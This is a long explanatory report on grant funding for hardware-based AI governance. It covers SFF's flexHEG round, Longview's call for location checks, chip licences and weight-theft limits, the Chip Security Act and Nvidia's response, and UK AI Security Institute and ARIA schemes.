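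In a flexHEG, information flows mostly one way. The parties publish new rules and owners load them, but the chips need not report anything back, so an owner could run them without an internet connection. When a treaty requires proof, the secure processor can sign a very limited statement, such as that a model with a certain hash took less than the permitted amount of computing. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), one of the report's authors, also described the idea as hardware security without hidden channels for surveillance. The talk cited HACMS, a DARPA project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs.

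Local checks can also prevent violations. An inspector who discovers an illegal training run afterwards can only recommend a penalty, which may be useless if the model has already caused a catastrophe.

The argument's weakness is that a flexHEG restrains only the chips that have one. Someone must make sure that factories fit the device to every accelerator and that nobody diverts accelerators before it is fitted. Petrie and colleagues call such diversion a major potential drawback of using a separate secure processor, and suggest random inspections of the supply chain. The memo's proposal doesn't cover searching for secret factories or tracing parts between known ones. The design would therefore probably move inspections from data centres to factories, which would still be a considerable gain because far fewer sites make advanced AI chips than use them.

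### What SFF offered

SFF set a deadline of 6 October 2024 for its $1 million to $4 million round and expected to award grants by the end of December. It wanted working prototypes within 12 months. Applicants could propose a single component, a design on paper or the full system. The call was built around one idea, but applicants could also propose to attack the design or challenge its assumptions.

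The round aimed to bring projects to a technology readiness level (TRL) of 6 or 7, typically from a starting level between 2 and 4. NASA developed this nine-point scale to describe how close a technology is to use. At level 2 there is only a concept, and at level 4 a component works in the laboratory. A prototype works in realistic conditions at level 6 and in its actual operating environment at level 7, while level 9 means a finished product with a record of successful use. An enclosure at level 7 would protect a working accelerator in a real data centre. The one-year timeline was ambitious, since Petrie and colleagues themselves expected the research and development to take several years.

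Applicants had to say what would count as success and when they would deliver it. For a prototype, SFF suggested a demonstration video, build instructions, code and circuit diagrams. Grantees had to release their intellectual property under open licences by default. The main exception was for work such as tamper-evident components, where publishing the design could help an attacker.

SFF was also willing to pay for speed. The application form asked how extra money could bring a project forward, and the grant agreement could include a further award for finishing by an agreed date. Two later estimates help explain the hurry. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argued that the technology should be ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies planned enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use the same hardware for years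 afterwards. They also estimated how long it would take to build flexHEGs into the accelerators themselves:

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Add the device to all leading chip designs | 1 to 4 |
| Wait for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI development | 2.7 to 3.9 |
| Total | 3.7 to 7.9 |

Even the shortest total runs to about the end of 2028, counting from Petrie and Aarne's report in April 2025. They therefore gave much of their attention to devices that another company could fit to existing accelerators, for example by replacing the network card through which an accelerator exchanges data with others. A small engineering company with a modest grant could more plausibly contribute to such a device, although outsiders could disconnect it more easily than one inside the chip.

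The eligibility rules fitted less well with the idea of a device that rival states would trust. SFF could pay companies and individuals only in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Charities elsewhere could apply, possibly on stricter terms, but a chip company in Taiwan or China could not.

### How the S-process divides money

SFF distributes money through its S-process, short for "simulation process". Funders supply the money and choose recommenders, who study the applications. For each applicant, a recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar would be, how much funding the applicant could receive before another dollar added no value, and how steeply the value falls between those points. These estimates define a marginal utility curve, which gives the value of each additional dollar.

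The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, based on how much they trust each person's judgement. A computer then simulates the spending in small steps, usually of $1,000. At each step, a funder gives the money to the recommender with the highest value on the funder's curves, and that recommender gives it to the applicant with the highest value on their own curves. The computer then updates the values and repeats the process until the money runs out. The recommenders discuss and revise their estimates throughout the round.

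In an invented example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $400,000 to divide between a company that makes enclosures and a university design study. Ana values the first dollar to the company at 8 points and the first dollar to the study at 7. Ben values them at 0 and 8. Each $100,000 an applicant receives lowers the value of its next dollar by one point, though never below zero. The funder trusts Ana and Ben equally, so they take turns allocating the money, in steps of $100,000 to keep the example short.

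| Turn | Recommender | Value of enclosure | Value of study | Money goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 8 | 7 | Enclosure |
| 2 | Ben | 0 | 8 | Study |
| 3 | Ana | 7 | 6 | Enclosure |
| 4 | Ben | 0 | 7 | Study |

The company gets $200,000 even though Ben thinks its project is worthless. A committee that averaged the scores would give the company nothing, because the enclosure's average score starts at 4, below the study's 4.5 for the last $100,000. In the S-process, one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded, whereas a committee usually rewards projects that nobody dislikes.

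The funder can limit a champion's influence by giving them fewer turns. If the funder gave Ben the first three turns and Ana only the last, the company would get $100,000. An applicant may also receive more by making a credible case for a large budget, even if nobody expects it to get the full amount. If the company had convinced Ana that it could use only $200,000 in total, Ana's value for the enclosure would have fallen from 8 to 4 after the first $100,000, and Ana would have given the second $100,000 to the study.

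SFF states that its recommendations do not represent the average opinion of the group. This suits early hardware research, where an unusual design may appeal only to the one recommender who understands it. However, the person most excited about a project is often the one who has overestimated it most. Discussion reduces this problem, but this round had only four recommenders to catch each other's mistakes. Two of them, Matthew Gray and Richard Mallah, agreed to let SFF publish their names.

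### The nine grants

SFF published nine recommendations totalling $4.1 million, slightly more than it had planned. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson; and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. FLI confirms its part in the round in its *2024 Grants*.

| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
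| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, security layers project | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, standards infrastructure project | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
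| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila, a Canadian AI research institute | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| Total | $2,699,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $4,099,000 |

Three companies, Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec, were due to receive about $3.03 million, or 74% of the total. Tallinn funded only companies, FLI funded only universities and nonprofits, and Borgeson contributed to all nine grants. SFF does not explain the split, but the most likely reason is legal, since a charity such as FLI can give to other charities and to universities with less paperwork than to a company. If so, companies depended heavily on a private donor being in the round.

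These sums are recommendations, and SFF warned that some grants might not happen if they proved too difficult to arrange. The smallest two would pay for at most a few months of one person's work, so they are very unlikely to have been for prototypes.

SFF describes the purpose of seven of the grants only as general support, and of the two to Earendil as general support of the named projects. In its call, SFF had asked applicants to define success precisely, but its list of grants does not include those definitions, so outsiders cannot compare what a team promised with what it delivered.

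### What the grants produced

If SFF paid on schedule, the 12 months for building prototypes ended around December 2025. Searches for work by the largest grantee, the hardware engineering company Amodo Design, turn up only an undated job advertisement, *AI Verification*. The company was recruiting for a wide range of verification roles and says it is developing proofs of concept for basic verification tools and running prototypes of full systems. The advertisement does not mention the grant or give any test results, but it does show that the company continued to treat verification as a substantial line of work. SFF's terms favoured open publication, so the lack of a public demonstration is a little disappointing.

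TamperSec's silence is easier to excuse because its product falls under the exception for tamper-evident designs. In a hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes an enclosure for AI hardware that would stop attackers from stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. The company was looking to hire two engineers and someone to develop the business. No prototype or test of the enclosure appears to be public.

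The results of the other seven grants, to Earendil, the universities, Mila and the Center for AI Safety, are not established.

One experiment is connected to SFF, though not clearly to this round. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes a security conference talk about destroying a chip when someone tampers with it. The speaker used commercial oil-industry detonators costing about $9 each on Nvidia P100 accelerators. The speaker thanked SFF for financial support without naming a grant.

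The detonator's placement mattered a great deal. A detonator in a hole drilled through the heatsink, the metal block that cools the chip, pulverised the chip, but one resting on top of the heatsink did not destroy it. Of the six tests with detonators, two pulverised the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker concluded that a well-placed detonator destroys the chip reliably, but one test of each arrangement cannot show that. The experiments covered only the response to tampering, not its detection. SFF had asked for a way to disable chips without creating serious new safety hazards, but explosives in a data centre would need permits, trained staff and containment that nobody had yet built or certified.

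Some of the money for flexHEGs came from outside the round. Longterm Wiki's *To support work on prototyping flexible hardware-enabled governors, or “FlexHEGs”*, a record in an online grants database, lists $500,000 from Tallinn to the company Saturn Data in 2024, which is more than TamperSec was due to receive.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites both TamperSec's enclosures and the flexHEG reports as possible ways to verify compliance. It proposes monitoring the cables into and out of a data centre instead, partly because it is so hard to make a chip that two rival states would both trust.

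## What did Longview's 2025 call want built for checking AI hardware?

SFF focused its 2024 round on one device, the flexHEG. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, invited proposals for a wider range of hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), including some that need only new software on existing chips. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* closed on 6 June 2025, and Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million.

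Consumer products already contain similar controls. Apple designs iPhones to block apps from outside its store, and Nvidia has limited how fast some of its graphics chips can mine cryptocurrency, to keep enough available for gamers. Longview wanted such features to enforce American export controls on AI chips, protect model weights from theft, and verify international agreements.

It listed five kinds of work:

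- designs and prototypes of HEMs
- tamper-resistant enclosures that fit around existing chips
- red-teaming, in which experts try to break new and existing security features
- a focused research organisation, meaning a full-time team with a single technical goal, to build flexHEGs
- workshops and conferences for researchers in the field

Proposals had to work with clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's leading chips. Longview preferred mechanisms that companies could adopt within one to five years through a firmware update or an added part. A new chip design would often have taken longer, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate.

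Unlike SFF, Longview was open to companies and individuals in any country. It strongly preferred projects that would publish their results openly, but would also give grants, without taking equity, to companies with a credible plan to sell the technology. Applicants started with an expression of interest of at most 300 words and did not need a finished plan. Longview offered to help strong candidates write one and to introduce them to collaborators. This suited a subject that draws on hardware security, cryptography and machine learning, because specialists in those fields seldom meet.

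### Timing a signal to locate a chip

Smugglers often declare that chips are going to a permitted country in Southeast Asia and then send them on to China, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper co-written by a company that sells location checks. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China by such routes. The American export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has few resources to track shipments across several countries.

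A chip that could prove its location would make this much easier. Satellite positioning is a poor solution because an owner can feed the receiver false signals. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study Longview drew on, found it more promising to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the landmark times the exchange, known as a ping.

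Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

An answer after 5 milliseconds places the chip within 500 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run straight and equipment along the route adds delay. If an importer moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the chip would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore and would fail a 5-millisecond test. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but not closer, because the owner cannot make the signal travel faster.

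How quick an answer must be depends on how close the nearest border is. A 5-millisecond answer would place a chip within 500 km of Hanoi, but that area includes part of southern China, so it would not show which country the chip was in. A 1-millisecond answer would limit the distance to 100 km, which does not reach the border. Longview asked for accuracy of roughly 100 to 500 km, and later estimates are better than that. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location checks, estimates about 50 miles (80 km). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

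Location verification also looks manageable to set up. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research showing that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. It also quotes Petrie, the flexHEG researcher and a former firmware engineer at Intel, who did not expect the necessary update to take Nvidia much work.

The method works only if the secret key never leaves the chip, because anyone with a copy could answer from somewhere else. The landmarks must also be honest and located where their operators say. An early prototype, built before Longview's call, depended on the server's main processor as well, which the chip's owner controls. Longview wanted researchers to remove that weakness, for example by having the Nvidia chip sign the answer itself, and to test the system against attackers who tried to steal keys or manipulate delays.

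A smuggled chip can also stop responding. A missing response gives inspectors a reason to visit the buyer, but it does not prove smuggling, because the chip may be broken or switched off. The check is therefore likely to be more useful for catching dishonest dealers than for recovering chips already in China.

### Licences that expire

Offline licensing would make a smuggled chip less useful, since its owner would have to keep renewing a licence, as in the flexHEG design. Here the licence would expire after a set number of operations or clock cycles, and without a new one the chip would slow down or lose important functions. The licensing body could refuse to renew licences for chips that failed a location check.

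A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would use up a licence for 3 × 10^21 operations in about 87 days of continuous work. Counting operations has an advantage over setting an expiry date, because an owner might be able to set back a clock. The chip does not need an internet connection, since its owner can load the licence onto it from a file.

Offline licensing depends on the chip having a stored key that the owner cannot overwrite and secure boot, which lets the chip start only with validly signed firmware. Without secure boot, an owner could load firmware that ignored the licence. Longview therefore wanted experts to attack these features in chips such as the H100, and was particularly interested in flaws that designers could fix only in the next generation of chips.

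The body that signs licences must also protect its own key. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed it could stop lawful owners from renewing theirs. Longview asked applicants how to store such keys safely and whether today's Nvidia chips could support offline licensing.

US Representative Bill Foster supported the idea in a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. He proposed combining proof of location with time-limited licences and suggested that countries could eventually cooperate on licensing.

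### Slowing the theft of model weights

Longview's third priority is to protect the model rather than control the chip. A company spends hundreds of millions of dollars training an advanced model, whose weights fit in a file of perhaps several hundred gigabytes. Users need only the model's answers, which are tiny by comparison. A device that limits how much data can leave the machine would let the answers through while making the weights very slow to steal.

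Suppose the weights take up 500 GB and the device allows 1 MB per second:

500,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days

The same file could leave in 40 seconds over a data-centre connection of 100 gigabits per second. One megabyte holds about as much text as a long novel, so the machine could still answer many people at once. A model that produced video would need a higher limit.

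The delay helps only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. All outgoing data must also pass through the limiter, which can't stop a thief from carrying away a disk. A thief who could compress the file to a quarter of its size would need only about a day and a half to send it. The limit has to cover the whole site, because ten machines that each held the weights and sent 1 MB per second could together send the file in 14 hours.

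Limiting bandwidth in software is easy, but a foreign intelligence service or an employee with special access to the company's systems might be able to bypass the limit. Longview therefore also offered to fund competitions in which some teams built limiters and others tried to get past them, possibly for large prizes. It noted that American export controls at the time required rate limits for advanced model weights stored in certain places, so a working device could already be used to meet a legal requirement.

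A similar device could limit the traffic between chips. Large training runs need very fast connections among many chips, so a cap on those connections would make such runs impractical but leave the chips useful for smaller jobs. In the simplest version, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of others. Longview was open to such proposals but ranked them below its four priorities.

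### Measuring workloads from outside

Longview wanted researchers to build sensors for verifying what a chip is doing from its power consumption, heat and electromagnetic emissions, which all change with the chip's work. Attackers have long used such signals to extract secrets from computers. The sensors could estimate how many cycles a chip had run or tell training apart from answering users' questions.

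Rahman and Tajdari's classifier assumes that the owner has not falsified the chips' own readings. A separate power meter in the data centre would remove that assumption, but somebody would have to make sure that the operator does not tamper with the meter or power some of the chips through a different cable. All such methods also assume that different kinds of work leave different traces even when the operator tries to disguise them, and the classifier struggled with disguised work.

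Sensors are attractive as a backup because they don't rely on the chip. If the chip's licence counter recorded a week of light use while a power meter recorded a week at full power, an inspector would know something was wrong.

Longview also mentioned workload attestation, in which a chip's owner can prove limited claims about a computation, as with a flexHEG. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the example of hardware that could confirm a model had passed a safety test without revealing anything else about it. Workload attestation would be more informative than a power meter but harder to build.

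### Which cheats can hardware deter?

Longview took its classification of adversaries from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues. A minimal adversary, such as a typical private company, is not looking for ways to break the rules. A covert adversary will break them if it expects to get away with it. An overt adversary, such as a hostile state, will break them openly and cares little about the consequences.

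Longview aimed its call at covert adversaries. It thought ordinary methods were enough for minimal adversaries, and that a determined state that physically held the chips probably could not be stopped. A covert adversary may give up if the risk of detection is high enough, so an imperfect device can still work.

The risk grows quickly with the number of chips. Suppose each attempt to open an enclosure has a 10% chance of detection, independent of the others. Then for a cheat who tampers with 50 chips:

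chance of escaping detection = (1 − 0.1)^50 ≈ 0.5%

A leading model needs tens of thousands of chips, so even a seal that often missed tampering would expose a cheat who had to open most of them. But it wouldn't if the cheat found a method that never left a trace, so Longview heavily emphasised red-teaming. It wanted tests that could convince observers with no technical training, ideally from a team that would attack the devices itself and also run competitions for other experts.

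SFF had asked for enclosures that made each attack expensive. Longview added a cheaper option, seals that show an inspector that someone has broken in but do not stop the intruder. One kind uses tiny random variations in a material as a fingerprint that an intruder cannot reproduce. Applicants could choose whether to protect a single chip, a circuit board or a whole rack of servers. A larger enclosure leaves more room for cooling, but technicians must open it more often for repairs. Inspections, cameras and rules against moving chips could make up for some of the hardware's weaknesses.

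This is a sensible target for export controls, because dealers and cloud companies have a lot to lose if they are caught. It is less reassuring for a US-China treaty, because either state might behave as a covert adversary while the treaty served its interests and as an overt one once it no longer did. The hardware could then warn the other side but could not keep the treaty in force.

### The missing list of grants

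Longview named no recipients in its call. It is unclear which projects it funded, how much it spent or whether anyone founded the flexHEG research organisation.

Longview suggested an initial grant of $2 million to $10 million for the research organisation, which would have hired its own engineers and tried to produce working flexHEGs within two to three years. The entire call had the same budget range, so a large grant to the organisation would have left little for anything else. Without that grant, the call could have supported between four and 22 projects at SFF's average of about $455,000 per recommendation.

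Funding a single organisation had a clear advantage over SFF's approach of funding separate teams, because a flexHEG's processor, firmware and enclosure have to work together. The risk was that one set of founders would receive most of the money before anyone knew whether the design could withstand an attack. Little is public about the prototypes from SFF's round, so a few smaller grants for independent researchers to attack existing components would probably have been a better first use of the money.

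### Back doors and surveillance

A mechanism that can restrict a chip might contain a back door, a hidden way for its maker or a government to take control. Longview acknowledged that this risk could be a significant barrier to trust, but it did not prioritize detecting back doors and offered to fund only surveys and position papers on the problem.

Later research suggests there will be no quick solution. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study from Oxford's AI governance programme, which Good Ventures supports, finds that no single technique gives enough protection against hidden changes to chips. It recommends several layers of checks by neutral bodies, with the strictest for the most important chips. Another Oxford study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), considers how states could check hardware and code together, and compares on-chip mechanisms with external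 devices.

The objection is more serious for treaties than for export controls. To enforce export controls, the United States needs to trust the mechanism, while foreign buyers need only accept it as a condition of sale. A treaty between rivals requires both sides to trust it. Location checks can therefore be useful long before anyone solves the problem of back doors, but a flexHEG for a treaty with China probably can't be useful until then.

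The objection has already influenced legislation. In May 2025, shortly before Longview's call closed, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to detect smuggled AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes location checks as one of the bill's main measures. Nvidia has publicly opposed back doors and kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that a location check is not a back door, since the owner can see and control the software. It also points out that the bill excludes any requirement for kill switches or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. This is a good defence of location checks, but the same exclusion seems to rule out using the law to require offline licensing, which slows down chips that lack a licence.

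The other common worry is surveillance. Longview told applicants to collect only the information a policy needs, so a check for export controls should reveal the country a chip is in but not its exact position. It also prioritised mechanisms that verify compliance locally instead of sending data to a central authority. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that the bill protects privacy because companies, not the government, would show where the chips are.

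Checking location seems to sacrifice little privacy, because an estimate accurate to 20 or 50 miles reveals little about a large data centre that satellites can already see. Sensors are more concerning, because a reading detailed enough to distinguish training from other work may also expose commercial secrets. Longview asked for assurances of privacy, but applicants would have had to show that a sensor could provide them.

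### Nvidia, Congress and location checks

Outside researchers cannot make Nvidia install a mechanism they design. Longview accepted that large chipmakers might design and make the final product. It hoped its grantees would sell them components, show that an idea worked, answer technical questions or write the software protocols. Applicants had to say which of these they planned to do and how it would lead companies to adopt the mechanism.

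Nvidia has since shown that a chipmaker can move quite quickly. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. By December, Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in and had demonstrated it privately, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025).

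The industry continued to resist a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course track chips, but had never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports both statements. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

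On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it already covered more than 100,000 chips. It uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This makes it close to the kind of location check Longview had wanted to fund.

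Fleet Intelligence still has important limits. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say what would happen to companies that refused or whether BIS would receive the data outside audits. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips and not on the H100. Well-resourced attackers might also be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted country.

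Three days after the announcement, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop the smuggling alone. The timing suggests that pressure from Congress did more than research grants to change Nvidia's position. But researchers had already worked out how a location check could work, which made it easier for lawmakers to argue their case.

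The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate would probably add the bill to its annual defence legislation. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill's supporters needed, agreed on 3 December to include it. Negotiators had not released the final text as of 4 December.

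The law may not lead to location checks on every exported chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the House committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose among several kinds, including periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or come with very little notice, because a company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment. This criticism is sound and also applies to Longview's plans, because seals that show tampering are much less useful if the owner has time to replace them.

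Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent advanced chips in a Malaysian data centre without moving any of them, and every chip would pass the check. Another bill in the same package, the AI Overwatch Act, includes separate language on this kind of remote access.

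## What has the UK government funded?

The British government has budgeted far more for research close to technical AI governance than private donors paid for the hardware calls of 2024 and 2025, but it has not run a call dedicated to the field. Two public bodies manage the money: the AI Security Institute, which is part of the government's science department, and ARIA, the agency for high-risk research where two of the flexHEG designers worked.

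| Scheme | Budget | Known awards | Part most useful to technical AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (AI Security Institute) | £4 million first phase of a promised £8.5 million | 20 | Incident investigation, confidential use of models, certification of AI agents |
| Challenge Fund (AI Security Institute) | £5 million | No public list | Human oversight and safeguards |
| Alignment Project (AI Security Institute and partners) | £27 million | 60 | Design of rules and institutions for deployed AI |
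| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | At least 18 | Proofs that a system stays within a stated level of risk |
| Scaling Trust (ARIA) | Nearly £50 million | 9 in the first group | Secure enclaves for AI agents, answers that come with proofs |

All five schemes are adjacent, though the first is close to inclusive. Adding up their budgets would give a misleading total, because companies and other governments supplied part of the Alignment Project's money. ARIA also contributed to it, so some money may be counted twice in the table.

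### Why look beyond the model?

The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the first notice of the scheme, argued that the risks of AI depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model itself. For example, if competing banks all buy the same carefully tested model, they may all make the same mistake on the same day and contribute to a financial crisis, a risk that testing the model alone would not reveal. Before this notice, the institute had concentrated on models.

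The AI Security Institute uses the term "systemic AI safety" for the protection of the societal systems in which people use AI. Its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* says that the funding scheme covered helping people recognise trustworthy content, even when much AI output is unreliable, but not training a model to make fewer factual errors. The institute already tested whether models could help someone carry out a cyber-attack. It now also wanted to know how vulnerable the country's infrastructure was to AI-assisted attacks and how to reduce the damage.

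Some of the suggested projects were clearly technical AI governance. Applicants could work on identifiers for AI agents, which, like number plates on cars, would let someone harmed by an agent find out who was running it. They could also study activity logs, incident reporting or "circuit-breaking algorithms", which are similar to the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. The institute also suggested hardware or software that monitors risks in real time while protecting privacy, citing a 2024 paper led by Aarne, one of the flexHEG researchers.

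The scheme is on the border between adjacent and inclusive, but on balance adjacent is the better description. One of the five general themes suggested to applicants was building governance tools, "both technical and institutional", which is nearly the name of the field. But the themes were only starting points, and the institute later grouped its 20 awards under seven headings that did not include governance tools.

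### Which systemic safety projects won?

The government announced the £8.5 million at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and opened applications on 15 October, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The first phase offered about £4 million in grants of up to £200,000 to UK-based organisations, which could work with foreign partners. Officials first advertised the scheme as "fast grants" in May 2024 and planned to make the awards in February 2025.

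*20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports that the AI Security Institute received more than 300 applications, which means fewer than 7% succeeded. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82, a panel chaired by the chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. The institute did not publish the size of each grant. Twenty grants at the £200,000 maximum would total the £4 million planned for the first phase, so either every project received the maximum or the phase cost less than planned.

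Three of the 20 projects clearly belong to technical AI governance, judging by their titles and the institute's short descriptions:

- Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi at Imperial College London are developing C3Infer, a framework for "compartmentalized, confidential, and certified" inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions. This is close to the problem that OpenMined tackles with secure enclaves.
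- Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is designing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. This could help fill the gaps in public incident databases.
- Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at the University of Oxford are studying agents that operate a computer, including how to evaluate them and certify that they are safe.

Other projects are arguably technical AI governance. Newton's Tree, a company, is working on the oversight of language models in clinics, and a team at the University of Leeds is studying the safety and governance of AI agents in telecoms networks. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is a partner in a project on AI in high-hazard industries, which makes it more likely to use the research. These projects can also be called AI assurance, which means producing evidence that lets a buyer or regulator trust a system.

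Most of the remaining projects are less closely related to technical AI governance, including a study of disinformation during security incidents, training for workers, and an Oxford project on how AI should handle choices in which no option is clearly best. If only the three clear cases count, technical AI governance received at most £600,000, or 15% of the first phase's funding. Including the three arguable cases would double that maximum.

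The largest grant, £200,000, was small by the standards of Coefficient Giving, whose grants usually started at $200,000 a year. £200,000 can pay for a university team to try out an idea, and the institute had asked for exploratory work. It had also promised to invite larger bids later to develop the best ideas into full research programmes.

That second phase does not seem to have happened. The institute closed the application window and reported that the 20 projects were under way, but it has not announced another round or explained what happened to the other £4.5 million. In March 2025 it opened the Challenge Fund, which covers some of the same ground, including failures of AI in banks, hospitals and energy grids. The government may have moved the money to that fund, though it has not said so. The funded teams lost the obvious next source of funding. Their projects were due to run for about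 a year, and there appears to be no public summary of the results as a whole.

### The Challenge Fund and payment in arrears

The Challenge Fund offered universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world £5 million in grants of £50,000 to £200,000, enough for 25 to 100 projects. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists the fund's priorities, which include preventing misuse, protecting critical systems and keeping humans in control of autonomous AI. The fund counts as adjacent to technical AI governance because research on any of these could help regulators indirectly. For example, a better way to test whether safeguards resist attack would make a legal duty to have safeguards easier to enforce.

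The institute's procedure was quick and could take eight to ten weeks in total. It answered a short first application within two to four weeks. A research sponsor from its staff then helped each shortlisted applicant improve the full proposal over about two weeks, and the institute made a decision within four more. For an academic, the sponsor is also a contact inside government who already knows the project and may want the result. The drawback is that ideas are likely to move towards what the staff already believe, which matters most for a proposal that challenges the institute's own methods.

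For about the first three months, the AI Security Institute paid Challenge Fund grant-holders only after they had finished their projects. Applicants complained that procedures were unclear and slow, and by June 2025 the institute had switched to reimbursing grant-holders monthly for work already done. The institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* gives cash flow, particularly in smaller organisations, as the reason for the change.

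The difference is large. Suppose a nonprofit has a £200,000 grant for a year and spends it evenly, at about £16,700 a month. Under the first rule it would have had to find the full £200,000 before receiving anything. Under the second:

money to find in advance = monthly spending × (1 + months between the end of a month and payment)

If the government pays one month after each month ends, the nonprofit needs about £33,000, one sixth as much. A new organisation with three staff and no reserves may still need a loan or a second donor to cover that, and one late payment could leave it unable to pay salaries. Payments also depend on reports on progress against agreed milestones, so a project that runs into trouble may run short of cash at the same time.

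Paying this way protects public money if a grantee fails to do the work, and without that protection the institute might have been more reluctant to fund groups with no track record. But the fund gave priority to research that would not happen otherwise, and the applicants with no other money, who can most honestly claim this, are also the least able to wait for payment. The institute can make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Making such an advance routine for small nonprofits would cost little and remove most of the problem.

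The fund received over 100 applications in its first three months and closed on 1 August 2025. Its notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, lists no winners, and neither do the institute's announcements. It is therefore unknown how much of the £5 million researchers received. The notice also marks the opportunity as unsuitable for voluntary organisations, although nonprofits had been invited to apply. This could have deterred small charities that relied on the website.

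### What does the Alignment Project show about scale?

Two days before the Challenge Fund closed, the institute opened the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. It started with over £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced its first 60 grants. That total was three times the Challenge Fund and the first phase of the systemic grants combined. The average grant was about £450,000, more than twice the maximum from either earlier scheme.

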